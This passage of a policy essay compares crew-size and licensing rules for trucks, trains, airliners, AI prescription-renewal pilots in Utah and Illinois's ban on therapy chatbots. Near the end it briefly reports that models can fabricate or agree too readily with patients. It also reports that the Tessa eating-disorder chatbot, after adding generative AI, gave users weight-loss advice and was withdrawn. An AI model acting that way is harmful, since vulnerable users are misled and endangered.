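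The opponents of driverless trucks have different interests. The Teamsters represent employees who would lose wages. Many of OOIDA's members own the trucks they drive, so Aurora is also their competitor, and it can run a truck through the night without stopping for a driver to sleep. Requiring a human operator would protect those owners from a cheaper rival as well as drivers from unemployment. It is debatable whether protecting jobs is a proper reason for such a rule, but a legislature that accepts this reason should say so, as Gadkari did in India. California's bills came close because they called for a report on employment alongside the one on safety. FMCSA's procedure did not cover employment, so drivers who feared for their jobs had to address their comments to the rule on warning triangles.

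## Minimum crews on trains and aircraft

American laws have explicitly required particular crew members on trains for more than a century. An Arkansas statute of 1907 made it an offence to run a freight train of more than 25 cars on any line longer than 50 miles without an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. In 1913 the state also required six people for switching (moving cars around a yard) in cities of certain sizes. Many other states passed similar "full-crew" laws. Railways were automating under these laws decades before anyone tried to take the driver out of a truck.

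### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

A fireman's original job was to tend the furnace of a steam engine. Diesel locomotives have no furnace, and railroads that had switched to them accused the unions of featherbedding, which means making an employer pay for workers it does not need. Congress averted a national rail strike in 1963 by sending the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators let railroads cut their crews. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Congress had not meant to displace the states' full-crew laws, so railroads in Arkansas still had to employ firemen.

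The railroads then argued that the Arkansas laws were an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, a challenge that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firemen v. Chicago, R. I. & P. R. Co* (1968). They admitted that a fireman was a valuable lookout on passenger trains, where nobody else rode in the cab with the engineer, but said other employees could keep watch on freight trains. Arkansas and the unions replied that firemen also passed signals, inspected the engine and took over from the engineer in emergencies, and that trains had become bigger and faster and now crossed busier roads. A district court sided with the railroads, finding that any gain in safety was negligible and not worth the money.

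The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the evidence was too mixed for a judge to overrule a legislature. Railway employees had described accidents that a fireman's lookout helped avert. Accidents rose between 1964 and 1966 while crews were shrinking, but they had already been rising before then. The justices held that how much safety to require was "essentially a matter of public policy" for elected representatives to settle. A court could not strike down a crew law for lack of convincing statistics or weigh the extra safety against the wage bill.

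The ruling left legislatures to decide whether a crew rule was still needed, without resolving whether firemen were. There was some reason to trust legislatures with the question, because they kept returning to it. Arkansas voters had decisively rejected repeal in 1958, and New York repealed two of its three crew laws in 1966 but kept the one that required a fireman in the cab. Still, even if the railroads could prove a requirement useless, they could remove it only by persuading the politicians who had passed it. Under the equivalence test for trucks, a company that produces the proof can get an exemption.

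The best evidence in the case came from the arbitrators, who concluded that freight trains seldom needed a fireman as a lookout. But they thought yard engines did need a fireman if they had no working dead-man control, a device that stops the train when the engineer lets go of it. Many engines in Arkansas had none. By then, the strongest reason for having a fireman was that the engineer might collapse, and a fairly simple device could deal with that. Arkansas law did not let the railroads use the device instead of a fireman.

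### The federal rule of 2024

The federal government was late to regulate crew size. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, proposed a rule and then withdrew it, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the withdrawal. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* quotes the railroads' trade body, the Association of American Railroads, as "frustrated and perplexed" by that decision. The agency then issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), which took effect that June. Every train must now have at least two crew members, an engineer and usually a conductor. Both must travel with the train and be able to talk to each other directly, but only one has to be in the cab.

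Most of the exceptions are for small railroads. Those that had run freight trains with one person for at least two years may continue if they notify the agency, and others may start if they do not carry the most dangerous materials. They must install an alerter, which sounds alarms when the engineer has not touched the controls for a while and then stops the train. They also need a plan for emergencies in which a second person would usually help. Work trains and locomotives running without cars can also qualify. A large railroad that wants one-person trains must submit a risk assessment, go through public comment and convince the agency that the trains would be at least as safe as with two people. If it is approved, it must report on safety every year.

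The agency admitted that it lacked enough data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits, but defended the rule as a precaution against foreseeable accidents, "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". It also pointed to a 41 per cent rise between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors. That rise is weak support for a second crew member. According to Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, none of the largest railroads used one-person crews, because their labour agreements prevented it. The accidents must therefore have happened mostly on trains that already had two people.

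The agency described in most detail a runaway train whose lone engineer has collapsed. By its own account, this is a danger when the locomotive lacks a device to stop the train, such as an alerter, so the example supports requiring alerters more than requiring conductors. The agency accepted alerters as part of the solution on small railroads.

Its other reasons are harder to address with a device in the cab. Somebody has to set hand brakes on a train left unattended, deal with a derailment or a chemical leak, and uncouple cars when an ambulance is stuck at a blocked crossing. Some American freight trains are nearly three miles long, so an engineer working alone would need about an hour to walk to the far end, leaving the cab empty. In 2013 a lone engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people.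 But Canadian investigators could not establish that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

The Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary", according to *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* (Lassen, 2024). Large railroads had proposed ground-based conductors as an alternative. A conductor in a van might well reach the back of a long train sooner than one walking from the locomotive, but only where there is a road. A better plan might allow ground-based conductors only on some routes. The special approval process could produce roughly that result if the agency were willing to grant approvals, but Vantuono expects them to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to get.

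Because the large railroads' contracts already provided for two-person crews, the rule's main immediate effect was on bargaining. A railroad can no longer offer its workers higher pay in return for giving up the second crew job unless the agency also agrees. This restriction is very valuable to the unions, whether or not the rule prevents accidents.

On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) decided, by two votes to one, a challenge brought by the Association of American Railroads, the short lines' association and several railroads. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*, despite its confusing headline, reports that the court upheld the rule and rejected all the railroads' arguments, including that it was arbitrary and exceeded the agency's powers. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, in part over the agency's change of position, according to Notice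 & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress had refused to legislate a minimum crew and that one-person trains have been running safely.

The rule therefore remains in effect under an administration that did not write it and is hostile to regulation in general. In September 2025, the agency's acting head said it had to remove ten regulations for each new one (Progressive Railroading, *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says*, 2025). The agency could repeal the crew rule, but it would have to justify the reversal in court, where its earlier withdrawal failed. Repeal could also hurt railroads, because the federal rule was meant partly to override differing state laws on crew size, and those laws could return.

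### One driver in Europe

Rinehart points out that European countries have moved to one-person crews on freight trains while the United States requires two people. This is good evidence that railways can run freight with one driver, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if American railroads did so. The European Union's standard for its main freight routes is a train of 740 metres, less than a sixth the length of the longest American trains. A driver can walk the length of such a train in under ten minutes, and a shorter train blocks fewer crossings when it stops.

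Comparing national accident rates would mix the effect of crew size with differences in train length, signalling and track. Better evidence would come from comparing the same lines before and after they removed a crew member, or similar American short lines with one and two people aboard. The annual reports that the 2024 rule requires could eventually supply some of this evidence. But they will come only from operations that the agency has already judged safe, and if it approves very few, the reports will contain little data.

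The mining company Rio Tinto has gone further, hauling iron ore in driverless trains in Western Australia since 2018. Its trains are long and heavy, but they run on the company's own line through nearly uninhabited land. The American rule requires crew members to travel with the train, which largely prevents similar experiments.

### How airliners lost their third crew member

Section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Composition of flight crew*, also requires airlines to have at least two pilots on the flight deck, one designated pilot in command and the other second in command. An airline may not use a smaller crew than the aircraft's certificate specifies, and one person cannot simultaneously fill two roles that require certification. For smaller commercial operators, section 135.99 requires a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

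Many early jets also carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. As those systems became more automatic, manufacturers designed aircraft for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, resisted the change. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the first Boeing 737s flew with three people in the cockpit partly because of the union's policy, although the aircraft's certificate required only two.

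The dispute escalated after August 1980, when the Federal Aviation Administration certified the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two. Pilots threatened to walk out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), the government averted a walkout by agreeing to appoint a task force. Its three members had 120 days to judge whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and commissioned their own analysis of the accident record.

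ALPA argued that a third person helped the pilots when they were busy, watched for other aircraft and was available if a pilot fell ill. The manufacturers and airlines replied that the third person had so little to do in a modern cockpit that boredom and distraction made flying less safe. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared accidents on scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted an accident as crew-related if federal investigators had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

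| Accident rate | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the top row comes mainly from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which a smaller crew would not have prevented. Crews of two look worse in the bottom row, but they flew shorter trips and so made more take-offs and landings per hour, and most crew-related accidents happen during take-off or landing. The second row is the fairest comparison and shows little difference. But it covers only 74 accidents, and the rates imply that about 23 of them involved crews of two. With so few accidents, the true rate for crews of two could have been anywhere from half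 the rate for crews of three to nearly 40 per cent above it.

Incident reports gave the union some support. In near collisions that crews of three reported and had seen coming, the third member spotted the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. That is about what one would expect if all three were equally watchful, and the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway. Crews of two also seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. The task force gave these reports little weight because pilots submitted them voluntarily and nobody verified them.

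McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They reached the same view of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. Airlines later flew all four with two pilots, and new airliners no longer carried a flight engineer.

The evidence about a third cockpit crew member in 1981 was nearly as inconclusive as the evidence about firemen in 1968, yet the fireman stayed and the third crew member did not. Much of the difference came from who had the burden of proof. Arkansas law already required a fireman, and the railroads failed to show that he was useless. In 1981 the regulator had already approved a crew of two, and the union failed to show that a third person would help. The task force also had a record of more than 19 million departures by jets with the smaller crew, whereas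 no study of single-pilot airliners has such a record today.

### The European study of flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have since asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider reducing the minimum crew from two pilots to one, in two stages. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole way alone.

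EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the work on the proposal to allow this during cruise. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then took a list of situations a crew might face, from a radio call to a fire, and asked how each would differ if one pilot were asleep.

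The difference was smaller than it sounds, because two-pilot crews already take naps. European guidance lets one pilot at a time take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The manufacturers wanted rest periods of 120 to 150 minutes. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

In the simulator, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews dealt with an engine fire just as well when it interrupted a rest period. Grogginess had no detectable effect on their performance, but the tests had few participants and could have missed a real one. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after one of them had been asleep, and pilots flying alone reported being bored. Several participants thought it unrealistic to expect a captain woken in an emergency to sit out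 a fixed recovery period.

The more serious problem was the loss of a second opinion. One pilot, dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin, at first made an error in choosing an airport to divert to, which was discovered only after the other pilot returned. We cannot estimate from a single error in a simulator how often this would happen. But in all the situations the researchers listed, such as autopilot failure or bad weather ahead, nobody would be there to check the lone pilot's decision. The researchers concluded that the aircraft or its procedures would have to provide that check, but the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to help.

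EASA therefore concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants further research and new technology before continuing. The finding is not a measurement showing that one pilot is less safe, and it leaves open what a redesigned cockpit could do. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, goes further than the study supports in holding that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. That may be true of current systems, but whether it remains true depends on what manufacturers build.

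### Back-up for a person and back-up for a machine

The second pilot is there mainly to back up the first, who may fall ill, misread instruments or choose the wrong airport. A colleague can object or take over, and a machine could do some of this. Illness is fairly easy to handle on a train because stopping is usually safe, so an alerter only needs to apply the brakes. An aircraft has to keep flying and then land, which a Garmin system can already do on some small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated.

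Such a system need not be as reliable as a pilot, because it would rarely be used. Suppose that a lone pilot collapsed on one flight in 100,000 and that the emergency system then failed one time in a hundred. That would cause one crash in ten million flights. If the same system landed the aircraft every time, it would crash one flight in a hundred. Automation could therefore be good enough to replace the back-up pilot for this purpose long before it could replace the pilot. However, a system that checked a lone pilot's decisions for mistakes would have to work on every flight, because the pilot makes decisions on every flight.

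The reasons for having a crew are different when the machine does the flying or driving and a person is the back-up. A driverless train has no engineer who might collapse, so it does not need a conductor for that reason, although someone may still have to reach the train to set its brakes. The person's main job would be to notice and correct the machine's errors. People find it hard to stay alert through hours when nothing happens, and the boredom of the pilots in the European experiment suggests that a second person to talk to may help.

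A pilot flying the cruise alone would be the autopilot's back-up, with no other pilot awake to take over. Two-pilot rules prevent this by setting a minimum number of pilots, but they don't specify what the second pilot is for. A manufacturer that built a system that could reliably land the aircraft after a pilot collapsed would therefore still have to ask the regulator how much of the second pilot's job it covered.

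## Prescribing drugs and giving therapy

American states are moving in opposite directions on two tasks that the law reserves for licensed health professionals. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software renews prescriptions, and in October the state let another company's software write new ones. In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer the public therapy from a chatbot. Officials in both states say their policies are good for patients, which raises the question of whether the evidence on the two tasks differs as much as the laws do.

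### Why drugs need a prescriber

Federal law sets out which drugs need a prescription but leaves states to decide who may write one. Section 503(b) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription for drugs that are unsafe to use except under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and the prescriber must authorise any refills. The section doesn't require the practitioner to be a doctor, and states have extended the power to prescribe to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and, in some places, pharmacists and psychologists.

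Congress wrote this rule in 1951. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. But manufacturers still largely chose which drugs to label as prescription-only, so the same drug could be sold with that label by one manufacturer and without it by another. The 1951 amendment required them all to use the same test, based on how dangerous the drug was.

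The argument for the rule is therefore that it improves outcomes, since patients can't easily tell whether a pill will interact with another or harm a weak kidney, and a trained person often can. It is less certain how much the rule helps. In *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (1987), the economist Sam Peltzman compared countries that enforced prescription rules with countries that did not, and found no sign that enforcement reduced deaths from poisoning. But countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

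### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that some applicants' products break current law. Those companies argue that legislators probably never meant to block such products.

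In October 2025 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company's AI may itself authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription, and the division will not take action against this as unlicensed practice. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and the office or the company can end it at any time. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

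The agreement also protects health professionals whose only role in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber". The division will not treat it as unprofessional conduct if they rely on the AI and never deal with the patient. Once the early stages of the pilot are over, a pharmacist could therefore receive a prescription that has a licensed person's name on it but that no licensed person has considered. Crootof and colleagues would call the named prescriber a stand-in.

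A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription unchanged for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but not controlled substances or injections.

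Human review decreases as the pilot proceeds. A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only a 10 per cent sample.

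### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026, all from the phase in which physicians approve every renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 9 per cent. Physicians judged 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

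Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six that the first reviewer wanted to hold, and it sent about nine to a physician unnecessarily. The six matter more for safety, though a request for more information does not mean that the renewal was wrong. A second physician looked at the disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that 97 per cent of the AI's recommendations were approved by at least one of the two physicians. The second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could only raise the approval rate. They would probably have questioned some of the other renewals if they had checked those too.

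Doctronic's own physicians did the review using information that its AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom that the AI had failed to ask about. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a more useful comparison because physicians also disagree. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

None of these figures measures harm. About three months into the pilot, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But even if all of the first 250 patients were unharmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one patient in 84, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. And because a physician approved every renewal, that result would reflect the physician's work as well as the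 AI's. In a stronger test, outside physicians would judge a mixture of the AI's renewals and those of ordinary clinics without knowing which were which.

### What happens in ordinary clinics

Utah's defence of the pilot centres on a comparison with ordinary clinics. Critics complained that Doctronic's AI does not see a patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that many human prescribers don't either. A clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict records requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most.

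The officials conceded that the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A full record is also most useful in long-term illness, because the right dose may change with a patient's kidney function or blood pressure. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, without requiring either.

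They argued in part that the list of drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum they proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory values for patients on three drugs that prevent clots. They also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The original list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The exclusion was therefore less complete than they argued, although their proposed changes would partly fix this.

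On the benefits, the office cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Renewal software could prevent only a fraction of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, including being unable to afford the drug. Other patients stop because of side effects or because they forget. The office says it has no robust evidence yet, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

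### The physicians' objections

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it was running. They consider a refill a clinical decision, because someone has to check each time whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Without that check, they argue, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

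Officials refused the next day. They argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care, since a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer only for the first phase, but the board's objection applied mainly to the later ones, when the physician would see the renewal afterwards or not at all. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

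The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals in the later phases until independent evidence shows they are safe. It pointed out that a high rate of agreement with physicians cannot show this by itself. This demand is stricter than the rule for human prescribers, who do not have to publish their error rates. But a flaw in the software could affect everyone who uses it, as with driverless cars.

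Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspending the pilot. It doubted that physicians' reviews would stay meaningful, because employers press reviewers to approve a machine's output quickly. This is a fair worry about the pilot's first phase, but it also counts against Public Citizen's own proposal to keep a physician responsible for every renewal.

Another concern was who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Patients whose prescriptions are renewed without a physician's judgement should at least keep their right to compensation.

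The case for suspecting physicians of protecting their income is weaker than it was for railway unions, because physicians have long complained about the hours they spend on refills. Some refill requests, however, lead to a paid appointment. Doctronic also has a commercial interest, as it sells video visits with doctors for $39.

### New prescriptions for acne

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when a pilot began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The service is open to adults in Utah whose acne is not severe. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to choose among topical treatments that people have approved in advance. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month.

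The stages resemble Doctronic's but are shorter. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. In the third, physicians check only a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's, the company's figure measures agreement with clinicians, not how patients fared.

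In law, a first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because nobody has yet diagnosed the patient. But a renewal can be more dangerous. The wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin and delay effective treatment by some weeks, whereas renewing a blood thinner for someone who has begun to bleed could kill them. Utah was sensible to limit each pilot by drug, since the legal distinction between new and repeat prescriptions is a poor guide to risk.

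### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a New England Journal of Medicine paper on the Doctronic pilot, told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's news bureau that the plain meaning of the federal phrase "practitioner licensed by law" is a licensed human. If so, a pharmacist who fills an AI-renewed prescription may be dispensing a misbranded drug. University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* mentions possible civil or criminal penalties.

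A second federal question is whether the software is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that the FDA's own guidance makes it one. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has not intervened. It told the Associated Press (2026) that it had authorised no AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA's continued tolerance, which a new administration could withdraw without changing the law.

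Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. The bill would count an AI system as a practitioner under section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. As of April 2026 the bill had not left committee.

Bressman takes the bill's existence as a sign that present law is at least unsettled. Utah's pilots would have trouble meeting the bill's terms. Doctronic's software does not appear to have gone through FDA review before its launch, and Utah's permission comes from an agreement with an agency rather than from a statute that names AI as a prescriber. Enacting the bill would give AI prescribing a secure legal basis but would also require more evidence than Utah did.

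Congress could also stop requiring a prescriber for the safest drugs. Under a rule that the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer may apply to sell a drug without a prescription if buyers first meet an extra condition, such as answering questions in an app that screens out people who should not take it. The app does not have to count as a practitioner to do this.

### Licensing the software

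Some reformers would keep licensing requirements but allow software to be licensed. Bressman and three colleagues propose this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They think the FDA's device rules suit a tool with one narrow function, such as spotting suspicious lesions on a scan, better than a general model that can interpret tests, choose doses and advise patients.

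Their scheme is modelled on a doctor's career. An AI would first pass technical tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a new doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence, and each hospital could narrow those permissions further. The developer would rerun the tests every year and report clinical results to a board. The board could put the AI on probation, order changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for the riskier functions, and developers for those the AI performs more autonomously.

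The supervised period matters more than the examination. Bressman has since acknowledged that passing a doctors' board examination is no longer a meaningful test for AI, because a model can answer the questions very well and still make things up or agree too readily with a patient. Under the proposal, a new federal board would ideally run the system, so that developers would not have to meet the requirements of fifty states.

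The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has drafted a model law that gives more weight to speed and to states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would license the company that operates an AI and treat that company as a new kind of healthcare provider. The company would start with a provisional licence inside a regulatory sandbox and receive a full licence after completing the sandbox. The licence would show whether the AI works under supervision or alone. A state official, advised by a nine-member board, could suspend or revoke the licence. Only four of the board's members must be practising health professionals.

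ALEC's draft deliberately makes it difficult to add restrictions. A rule that materially limits what licensed AI companies may do would need six of the board's nine votes, plus written findings that there is substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that no less restrictive rule would deal with it. Requiring written findings is useful, and Oregon's petrol law would have benefited from a similar requirement. But evidence about a new system is scarcest when it first reaches patients, so requiring substantial evidence puts the burden of proof on those trying to protect patients when they are least able to meet it. The draft also describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device, but a state legislature can't decide whether federal device regulation applies.

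If a regulator revoked a system's licence under either proposal, the developer would lose the revenue from every patient the licence covered, which may be an even stronger incentive than the threat of losing a career is for a doctor. But revocation would also be harder to use, because withdrawing a popular system would leave all its patients without it on the same day.

### Illinois's therapy law

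ALEC's draft includes a class of licence for AI that provides therapy or coaching to people who already have a diagnosis, a referral or a condition they have identified themselves. Such a service would be illegal in Illinois. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act was among the first laws to prohibit AI from making therapeutic decisions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

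The main prohibition applies to everyone. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This is an explicit requirement. Therapy means services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Other clauses tell licensed therapists how they may use AI in their own work:

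| Use of AI by a therapist | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements | Allowed, with the therapist fully responsible |
| Keeping records and notes, analysing anonymised data, finding referrals | Allowed, but the client must receive written notice and consent if the AI records or transcribes a session |
| Producing treatment plans or recommendations | Allowed only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
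| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Prohibited |
| Communicating with clients therapeutically | Prohibited |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Prohibited |

The act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassuring someone in distress. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

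The legislature's stated purpose was to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. When the department announced the law, it added that the act would protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers. The act makes no exception for AI shown to be as good as a therapist, so even a chatbot that outperformed therapists in every trial would be illegal. The aim of protecting jobs may explain this, since safety alone does not.

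Other states' laws vary. Two months before Illinois acted, Nevada prohibited companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, with penalties of up to $15,000. It also barred public schools from using AI to do their counsellors' mental health work. Rhode Island added its own restrictions on AI in therapy in 2026. California more narrowly barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

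As with prescribing, Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. A 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are not human, and limits companies' advertising through them and sale of what users reveal. A company that involves licensed therapists in development and documents its safety testing gains a legal defence. Utah has also approved a pilot in which an AI from Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, including antidepressants. Illinois, by contrast, bars therapists from letting an AI comfort a client.

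### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built and trained for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. That is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, and it was still present four weeks later. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot.

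Comparing Therabot with a waiting list may have made it look more effective, because people on a waiting list know that they are not being treated and may put off seeking other help. Researchers also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be at risk, for example after mentioning suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial is therefore good evidence for a chatbot that clinicians monitor, but weaker evidence for an unmonitored one.

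Studies of earlier systems support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety Using a Fully Automated Conversational Agent* (2017), Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 34 young adults a scripted chatbot called Woebot and 36 others an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen moderately more in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen about equally in both. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health and well-being* (Li and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 randomised trials and found that chatbots reduced depression and distress, but the improvement in general well-being was small enough that it could be due to chance.

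The people in the comparison groups did not have a therapist, so these trials don't show whether a chatbot is as good as one, which is the important question for patients who can afford a therapist and get an appointment. But a waiting list is a fairly realistic comparison for people who would otherwise get no care, which is a common situation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 people in the state lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare.

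### Failures, and the people a ban leaves out

A favourable trial does not protect patients if the product changes afterwards. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) tested a scripted chatbot called Tessa on 700 women at risk of an eating disorder and found that it slightly reduced their worries about weight and shape. After the trial, the company that operated Tessa added generative AI. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew the chatbot after it gave users advice on losing weight. The Stanford scholar Michelle Mello has warned that a vendor in Utah's prescribing pilot could similarly change an approved system without the scrutiny it first received.

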